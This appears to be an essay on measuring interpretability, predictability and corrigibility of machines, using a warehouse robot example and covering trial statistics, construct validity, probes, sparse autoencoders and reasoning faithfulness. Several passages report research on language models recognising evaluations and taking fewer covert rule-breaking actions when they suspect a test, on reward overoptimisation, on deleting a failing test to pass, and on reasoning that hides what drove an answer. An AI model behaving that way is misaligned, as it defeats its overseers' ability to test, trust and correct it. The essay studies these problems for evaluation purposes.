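Format A has the higher mean under the original scoring, but format B has the higher mean under the other. The ratings contain only an order, so they give no reason to prefer either scoring. A has the higher median, or middle rating, under both, and Open Measure's *Ordinal Scale (Dictionary Entry)* lists medians and percentiles as suitable for an ordinal scale. But the median leaves out the two people who understood format B best. Comparing means is safe when one format does at least as well as the other at every percentile, because then no rescoring that keeps the order can reverse the result.

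Metrologists count ordinal results, which only put things in order, as measurements. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the vocabulary's next edition, keeps that position after a review. Ranking two robots by interpretability can therefore be a measurement, but "30% more interpretable" has no meaning on a scale that gives only an order.

The number of correct forecasts is on a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal steps, but the predictability it is meant to measure may be only ordinal. Equal steps in the count are not necessarily equal steps in predictability. Going from 98 to 99 correct forecasts in 100 halves the driver's errors, while going from 50 to 51 reduces them by only 2%.

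### Behaviour in conditions that may never arise

All three properties are dispositions, meaning they depend on what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. This affects corrigibility most, because a machine may run for months before anyone needs to correct it. If nobody presses the stop button during a year of work, the log of that year cannot show whether the button works.

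Tests can only sample the conditions. Suppose an engineer divides the robot's situation coarsely into five speeds, four loads, four current actions and three levels of battery charge. That makes 240 combinations, so the 200 trials in the robot's stopping requirement can't cover each combination even once.

Engineers routinely deal with dispositions, though, and usually succeed. They find the strength of steel by breaking samples, and can then rely on untested bars because they have a theory that connects the tested cases to the others. Likewise, if the robot's brakes stop the heaviest permitted load at the highest permitted speed in 0.6 seconds, the physics of braking gives good reason to expect them to stop the robot with a lighter load at a lower speed too.

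No comparable theory covers the robot's network. It might stop for a person at 1.2 and 1.4 metres but continue at 1.3, because nothing in its training rules this out. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms, one robust and the other brittle. A test that only records behaviour can't distinguish them unless it happens to include a case where the brittle one fails.

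Lee and colleagues argue that studying mechanisms could supply the missing theory if claims about them were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They also report how far many current methods fall short of this. In one case, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify an internal feature linked to a language model's refusal of requests, but the feature failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text. For now, looking inside a network gives engineers more indirect evidence, which they still have to test.

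### The person is part of the result

A machine's interpretability depends partly on the reader, its predictability partly on the forecaster, and its corrigibility partly on the operator. Two readers can therefore disagree about which of two machines is more interpretable.

Suppose the maker tests two kinds of record. Engineers correctly explain 90% of the robot's stops from record A and 75% from record B. Temporary workers explain 40% from A and 70% from B. If a fraction e of the test panel are engineers, A scores 40 + 50e and B scores 70 + 5e, so A scores higher only when engineers make up more than two-thirds of the panel. A supplier could therefore determine which record scores higher by choosing who is on the panel, while still reporting accurate results.

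Metrologists have a similar problem with temperature, and they solve it by agreeing on reference conditions. JCGM describes measuring a steel rod in a room at 23 °C when the length wanted is the one at 20 °C. Someone who knows how steel expands can correct the length, by about 0.04 mm for a one-metre rod. An engineer can also specify a reference reader, such as a shift leader with one hour's training. But she has no formula for calculating a temporary worker's understanding from a shift leader's, so she has to test both.

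Testing people also changes them. A driver who has watched 100 recordings of the robot is better at predicting what it will do, so a second test with her measures something slightly different. Instruments can also change what they measure, as in JCGM's example of a voltmeter that lowers the voltage of the battery it is connected to. An electrician can calculate the correction from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter, but the tester has to recruit new drivers.

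### What a run of clean trials supports

Some requirements are that something must never, or almost never, happen. These matter most for predictability, because people who work beside a machine come to rely on it and are then unprepared for a rare surprise.

Suppose that the robot fails with some unknown probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the chances in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

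(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand. If the true failure rate were 1%, a tester would see 300 clean trials in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. If one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs roughly 475 trials to support the same 1% bound.

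The 200 successful presses in the robot's stopping requirement therefore support a failure rate below 1.5%. If staff press the button 500 times a year, it could still fail seven times a year. The engineer would want a stronger reason to trust the button, and she has one because she can inspect its wiring, which bypasses the network.

The numbers are worse for the controller, which chooses an action 36,000 times an hour. A surprise in one choice out of 10,000 would mean 3.6 surprises an hour, and 30,000 trials without a surprise would be barely enough to rule out that rate.

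The robot makes 30,000 choices in 50 minutes, but these are far from independent trials, because successive choices are a tenth of a second apart and the readings barely change between them. In the extreme case, a tester who replays the same readings 300 times to a frozen network gets the same answer every time and has run only one trial. Or suppose she runs 30 trials in each of ten aisles, and the robot either always copes with an aisle or never does. She then has ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%, whereas the formula for 300 trials would have given her 1%.

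The sample also has to represent actual operating conditions, as ISO/IEC asks, because even a small mismatch can make the results misleading. Suppose the robot fails half the time when a person is crouching and never otherwise. If one person in 1,000 crouches in the tests, the robot has an 86% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. But if one person in 20 crouches in the warehouse, it fails there in 2.5% of encounters. The engineer may not know in advance that crouching matters, so she can't be sure she has sampled it properly.

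In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that statistical testing would take too long to be practical for systems that must almost never fail, such as the flight controls of an airliner. A common target for such systems is fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

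Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system chooses an output by vote. If the versions failed independently, three programs that each failed once in 1,000 hours would very rarely fail together. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence by experiment at the level required would take the same testing that the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

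In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a system is to keep working after a period without failures. If a tester starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is roughly t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore only about one half. They concluded that combining other evidence, such as good engineering practice and a record of improvement as developers fixed faults, helps, but not enough to validate the most extreme requirements.

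A few hundred well-chosen trials can still give a buyer good evidence that the robot makes no more than one unnecessary detour in 100. To support a claim that something never happens, the engineer does better to rely on the machine's structure where possible. She can read all 12 rules in the rule table and confirm that none lets the robot continue when a person is within 1.5 metres, but she would still have to test the program that detects people.

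### Machines that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that the machine behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2015, the United States Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

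The philosopher C. B. Martin described the logic of such cases in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). He imagined an electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Every test finds a current, even though the wire is dead until somebody tests it.

A trained system can come to treat tests differently without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to do so. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. Given one test transcript and one real one at random, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The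 human comparison group scored 0.92. These models date from early 2025, and later ones may well do better.

A test can mislead if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that this happens. They studied covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds information. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they took fewer covert actions when they were aware of this than when they were not.

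This is a particular problem for corrigibility, because a correction in a test may look unlike a correction in use. Suppose that an AI agent recognises 80% of the tests in which someone tries to stop it, and always complies in those. If it complies in all 300 trials, only the 60 that it didn't recognise as tests provide evidence about how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. In practice the tester doesn't know the 80% figure, so she can't adjust the bound with confidence.

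The warehouse robot is much less worrying, because its training never rewarded it for behaving differently in tests. It could still respond differently to a test dummy because the dummy reflects the laser unusually. An unannounced test with a real stop command during an ordinary shift would reduce both problems, but it would disrupt some of the day's deliveries.

### Proxies that become targets

A proxy may track a property well until someone has a reason to improve their score on the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control, and people in many other fields now call the same effect Goodhart's law.

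Selection alone can let a machine pass a predictability test that it should fail, even if the maker is honest. Suppose that a maker has 20 versions of the robot's network and that drivers can forecast 85% of the actions of each one. To pass, a version needs at least 90 correct forecasts in 100. Each has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The maker sells the version that passed, but it is no more predictable than the other 19. A fresh test of that version alone would probably expose the error, so a buyer has good reason to ask how many versions the maker tried.

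Training against a proxy is more powerful than selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in a controlled experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model's scores as the gold standard, in place of human judgement, and trained other models to imitate those scores as proxies. Then they optimised a language model's answers to score well on a proxy, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold-standard score.

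The proxy score and the gold score rose together at first, but with more optimisation the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. When the researchers optimised by generating many answers and keeping the best, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation against the proxy lowers it. An engineer who trains a robot against a proxy for interpretability has no gold score, and so can't see the peak as the researchers could.

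Training to a measure is especially risky for interpretability, because people who read an explanation usually can't check whether it is true. If the maker trained the robot's record-writing program to produce records that shift leaders rate as clear, the program might learn to name a pedestrian as the cause of every stop, since that is always easy to understand. The robot's interpretability requirement therefore includes a separate check that the named cause is the true one. The maker could eventually train the program to pass that check too, but a program is less likely to pass both checks by accident when they fail for different reasons, and less likely still when the maker doesn't see one of them in advance.

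### Whether a test measures what its name says

Researchers in psychology and education have long studied this problem under the name construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A construct is an abstraction, such as a pupil's ability, that nobody can observe directly. The idea is also familiar to software engineers, since an ISO/IEC standard includes an annex on the reliability of measurements and the validity of quality measures.

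*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applied these ideas to computer systems that make decisions about people. It separates reliability, or whether repeated measurements give similar results, from validity, which it divides into several questions that can be investigated. The forecasting test for the robot shows how this works.

The engineer can first check whether the test covers the whole property. It uses recordings from day shifts, so it leaves out predictability at night. She can then compare the test with other signs of the same property. If drivers forecast one robot better than another but brake for both equally often, either the forecasts or the braking must depend on something other than predictability. Scores should also not depend on things unrelated to the robot. If they rise when she switches to sharper video, they partly reflect video quality. Perhaps the most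 useful check is whether good scores are followed by fewer near misses in the aisle. Jacobs and Wallach also ask what happens once people start to use a measure, including the problems that arise when it becomes a target.

A proxy can be very accurate and still fail these checks. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill white patients, so at the same score they were considerably sicker, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

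The same questions often have weak answers for tests of AI systems. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without those, a reader can't tell whether a small lead reflects a better model or luck. Even with them, a reader would still need to establish what the score means.

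Lee and colleagues give an example in which the score clearly measured something else. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. On popular datasets for this task, models could often find the right answer from only one of the sentences, using patterns in how people had worded the examples. A high score was therefore weak evidence that a model understood how two sentences relate. Researchers discovered this by withholding one of the sentences, which should have made the task impossible to do well. A tester could run a similar check for the robot by showing drivers the recordings with the robot blanked out. If the drivers still forecast its actions well, the test is mostly measuring how well they can infer those actions from the rest of the aisle.

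### The comparison with temperature and intelligence

One might object that this problem is not unique to machines. Nobody can observe temperature directly either, yet scientists now measure it to tiny fractions of a degree.

The history of the thermometer shows what it took to validate an indirect measure. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how early investigators could check a thermometer only against sensation or other thermometers. They first needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, but even these turned out to vary with pressure and other conditions. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both ends of the scale also disagreed by several degrees in the middle, and investigators had no independent way to determine the true temperature and see which was right.

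In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of a single type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. This gave scientists the known relationship between reading and temperature that indirect measurement requires, so they could explain why each instrument erred and correct for it.

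Intelligence testing has had mixed results. Scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and they predict some things well. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general mental ability at 11 and overall examination results at 16. But psychologists have no agreed theory of what the tests measure that is comparable to Kelvin's. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), James Flynn reported that average scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a single generation. He doubted that people had become so much more intelligent, and concluded that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence. A test can predict well among similar people at one time and still mislead in comparisons between generations.

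Measuring interpretability, predictability and corrigibility is at present more like measuring intelligence than measuring temperature. Water always boils under the same conditions, but machines change with every new version, and some change their behaviour in response to the test. Forecasting scores may help a buyer choose between two similar robots for the same warehouse, but using the same score to compare a robot with an AI agent would be risky.

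Engineers have an advantage over psychologists because they can build machines with known faults. A robot's maker can add a line of code that picks a side aisle at random, or rewire the stop button so that it fails once in 50 presses, and then give the altered and original robots to a tester who doesn't know which is which. If a predictability test rates the random robot as equal to the original, the test is no good. Such robots can serve as rough reference points for a test, at least for the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to build.

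## Measuring interpretability

The working definition of interpretability covers both people and automatic tools as readers, and each needs a different test. An engineer eventually has to test the robot's rule table with people to find out whether they can read it. She checks whether a monitoring program can read the network by comparing the program's output with facts she already knows.

Lipton (2016) objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several different properties, even for human readers. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if someone can put into words what each input, stored number and step means. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will always reach the same solution. Lipton treated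 explanations produced after the fact separately, because they can be useful without showing how the model works.

The robot's rule table is simulatable and decomposable. The network is neither, although anyone can say what each of its 360 distance readings means. A supplier who calls a machine "interpretable" should therefore say which property they mean, because a buyer can learn little about the others from a test of one.

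*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability into three levels. Functionally grounded tests involve no people and use a formal quantity, such as the number of rules, as a proxy. Human-grounded tests give people a simplified task. Application-grounded tests have people do the real job with the real system. Each level takes more time and money than the one before and gives more direct evidence.

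### Counting the parts

The easiest approach is to count something about the model's form, such as the 12 rules in the robot's table or the 200,000 weights in the network. For a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of questions, the usual count is depth, the largest number of questions used for any one case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

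Engineers can count a model's rules consistently and still be measuring the wrong thing. A tree of yes-or-no questions with a depth of 20 can have about a million end points, too many for anyone to survey, yet each decision follows a path of at most 20 questions. A shift leader who wants to know why the machine stopped could trace that path in a few minutes, but a developer looking for gaps couldn't check the whole tree. Lipton similarly distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one output.

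Counts also leave out what the terms mean. If the maker renamed the three facts in the robot's table x₁, x₂ and x₃, the table would still have 12 rules, but a new employee couldn't use it. Counts from different kinds of model aren't comparable either. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, meaning typical past examples. They recommend functionally grounded tests mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

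### Asking people to work out the output

Simulatability tests are the most common way to involve people without disrupting real work. In forward simulation, a reader gets an input and either the model or an explanation of it, then predicts the model's output, even if she thinks that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, she also sees the output and says what change to the input would have produced a different output. For example, if the robot stopped because someone three metres away was walking toward its path and the side aisle was blocked, a reader of the table should answer that the robot would have detoured if the side aisle had been free.

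*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no fixed protocol for tests of interpretability. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a model's output, while the 2020 study counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about formulas. Scores from the two methods are not comparable, so an interpretability requirement has to specify both the method and the pass mark.

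The raw score can also be misleading. Suppose the engineer takes her cases from a busy aisle where "slow" is the right answer 70% of the time. Someone who answers "slow" every time scores 70% without reading anything. Now suppose that readers who study the network and its documentation score 72%, and readers of the rule table score 95%. A fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement that each group achieved:

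(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For the network this is 0.02/0.30, or 7%, and for the table it is 0.25/0.30, or 83%. The network's readers have learned almost nothing, even though the raw scores make it look fairly readable. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the same calculation, written as 1 minus the ratio of the error to a control's error, to judge how much information a program can extract from a language model.

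Even the 7% may be due to chance. If the test has 100 independent cases, a score of 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so its difference from 70% is not statistically significant.

The result also depends on the baseline. People who see the aisle but not the table can use common sense, and might score 80%. Compared with them, the table's readers gained 15 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 75%, and the network's readers did worse than people with no documentation. The engineer therefore needs a control group that sees the same scenes without the explanation.

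She should also report the score for each action, because a good total can hide failures on a rare one such as stopping.

### Simulating a model and noticing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who can simulate a model are better at noticing when it is wrong. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and published their hypotheses before each one.

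Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model that used either two or eight features of an apartment, and either showed or hid the calculation. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups must have come from the presentation. The two-feature calculation was easy to do on paper. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

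In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict (p < 0.001). But their own price estimates followed the model no more closely than those of people who had the eight-feature model with its calculation hidden (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate on average than the people using it.

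The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula values it at about $1.5 million because it ignores how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment needs. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model. Simplifying the model by using fewer features had no strong effect on whether people noticed mistakes.

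A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation disappeared. The fourth experiment tested one possible explanation for the disadvantage, that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. Without a warning, people who saw the calculation again did worse. When the researchers displayed a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, they found no significant difference between the groups.

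These participants were members of the public using one linear model, and a shift leader who works beside the robot every day might do better. Still, a good simulatability score is not enough to show that staff will catch the robot's mistakes. To test that, the engineer would have to plant mistakes and count how many staff report. For example, she could show shift leaders recordings in which the preliminary program mistakes a person for shelving. She might also learn more from adding a lamp that signals an unusual scene than from displaying the rules.

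The experiments also give some evidence for visible models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the model's coefficients that it overvalued bathrooms. Reading the model helped people who had time to study it and were looking for faults, as a developer would be.

A test with planted errors is close to an application-grounded test, in which shift leaders would use the robot's records to find real faults during real shifts. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help others do the same job. Such tests take time and have to be designed for each application. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of research on language models, found that researchers rarely ran them.

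### Probes

To read a network automatically, engineers often start with a probe, a small program trained to recover one fact from the network's activations (the numbers its units pass on). Suppose the engineer wants to find out if the robot's network represents whether the side aisle is free. She runs 5,000 recordings through the frozen network, saves the activations from one layer, and labels each recording with the true answer. She trains the probe on 4,000 recordings and tests it on the other 1,000, and it gets 92% of those right.

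That score could mean that the network represents the fact or that the probe itself computed it. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a powerful enough probe can recover any property computable from the original input.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task uses random labels, so a probe can succeed at it only by memorising. The engineer could toss a coin for each of the warehouse's 200 storage bays and train a second probe to name the label of the bay the robot is passing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

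selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the second probe scores 60%, the selectivity is 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32. Selectivity can reveal a difference between probes with similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that, in labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, a probe of one layer of a trained language model was about as accurate as a probe of a random representation but much more selective.

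The control task is imperfect because accuracy on it depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. If the robot's network keeps track of which bay it is passing, the coin-toss labels become easier to memorise and selectivity falls, even though the network represents the side aisle just as well as before. An engineer can deal with this by reporting both accuracies and the results for an untrained copy of the network.

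Probing sometimes gives a clear result. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on a nested-bracket task reached 100% accuracy, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed near 24%, the accuracy expected from position alone.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. The robot's network might represent whether the side aisle is free but never use that information to choose an action. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a simple probe can't read.

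### Sparse autoencoders

An engineer who trains a probe has to know what she is looking for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what a network represents without choosing the facts in advance. The difficulty is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations x from one layer and converts them into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z. In the basic version, training minimises

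‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of z a feature, and hope that each will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a person beside the left-hand shelves.

The simplest score is explained variance, which is 1 if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always giving their average. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced a standard set of tests, notes that many researchers optimise the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy despite its known limitations. Neither measure shows whether the features are the ones the network uses.

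Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The features they recovered were mostly the most common ones. This would be a serious weakness in a safety check, because an engineer may care most about a rare feature such as a crouching person.

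Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for the quality of feature descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of probing with individual features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. A description score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something real, since largely random features score 0.87. Autoencoders may well find something real even so, because the restricted versions still had parts that could learn.

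Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench tests. He ran each five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, and found that two description scores, each from a single run, had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was reliable. Scores on two other tests got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

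Some newer scores do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in images. One of its scores fell almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder, as it should, while another measure gave the untrained one a higher score. An engineer can run the same check with an untrained autoencoder before relying on any such score.

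### Descriptions written by a language model

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine one by one, so researchers have language models describe them. They collect passages that strongly activate a feature, and one language model reads these and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". A second model, the scorer, uses the description to make predictions about passages that the first model didn't see. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of using these predictions to score a description. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

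| Score | What the scorer does | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token | Correlation with the true activity |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the feature | How well it separates them from random passages |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens fit the description | How well it separates right marks from wrong ones |
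| Purity | Rates how well ordinary passages fit the concept | Whether the feature is most active on those that fit |

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a simpler score: the fraction of passages for which the scorer correctly predicts whether the feature is active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers have not agreed on which score to use and often choose one without justifying it.

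A score should at least be repeatable. van der Ben and colleagues measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is close to 1 when features keep their scores under different conditions. When they only reworded the descriptions, the intraclass correlation for simulation was 0.86 on one language model and 0.93 on another. When they drew a new random sample of passages, it fell to about zero on both. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Averages over many features were much steadier, so an autoencoder's average score may be repeatable even if the score of the one feature an engineer wants to monitor is not.

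It is also unclear whether the scores depend on the descriptions at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about the internal features of language models. The website had cut most passages so that the feature was most active on the middle token, the ninth of 17. The marks in these passages therefore usually included the middle token, while the marks in passages that didn't activate the feature almost never did. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, the mean of its accuracies on the two kinds of passage, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read the descriptions.

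Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code because the stored runs don't include them. If the marks in the inactive passages were in random positions, the rule's score would fall to 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. But a different rule, which only counts the marks wherever they are, scored 0.969. The language models showed little sign of using the marks' positions, so their scores aren't necessarily inflated. However, a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description can do better.

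Chen also derived the best score that such a rule can achieve:

best score = ½(1 + D)

Here D measures how much the pattern of marks differs between active and inactive passages, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If a tester makes the patterns the same, D is 0 and no rule that uses only the marks can score above 0.5. A simpler safeguard is to swap the descriptions between features and score them again. On passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activity when given the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when given the wrong ones. That gap is much better evidence than a high score alone that the descriptions contain information about their features.

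None of these scores measures whether the feature affects what the model does. They can also be high for a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights could get scores similar to those for fully trained models.

### Testing whether an explanation is true

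Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Readers can't judge this from the explanation alone, so testers either change something that should change the explanation and check whether it does, or change the claimed cause and check whether the output changes too.

Adebayo and colleagues took the former approach in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, such as certain scanner readings for the robot. For the simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map of how sensitive the output is to each input consists of w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the map. The same should hold for a large network. If the engineer replaces all 200,000 weights with random numbers and the map still highlights the pedestrian, the map shows where objects are in the scan and doesn't help explain the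 network.

Some popular methods failed this test, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). The review also describes a companion test, in which researchers shuffle the labels in the training data, retrain the model and check whether the maps change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the task. Its researchers built images with more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these images. A failure may therefore be due as much to the test images as to the method. A pass also has limited value, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong readings.

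An engineer can test the explanation more directly by intervening on the claimed cause. The robot's interpretability requirement already calls for this with the scanner readings, and she can do the same inside the network. If a feature seems to represent a person ahead, she sets it to zero and checks whether the robot stops slowing down for people.

Lee and colleagues describe several ways in which such interventions go wrong in language models. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Sometimes several features seem to control the same behaviour, and researchers have no principled way to decide which is the real cause. They also give the example of a feature that is active for every male doctor in the training data. Nobody can tell from those data whether it represents doctors or men, so a tester needs cases that separate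 the two. Similarly, if everyone in the recordings wore a reflective vest, the robot's "person" feature might actually represent vests.

A negative result is also ambiguous. If the robot still slows down after the engineer removes the feature, the feature may have been irrelevant, or the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction (one pattern across the activations) doesn't test whether the network needs the information. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information is still there.

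### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This is by far the easiest part of an AI agent for a person to read, and it can be very informative. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test to make its program pass, its operator has a good reason to step in. But the fact that the reasoning is easy to read is not evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its decision.

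Researchers can test faithfulness by giving a model information that changes its answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions that information. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates could be quite different for later ones.

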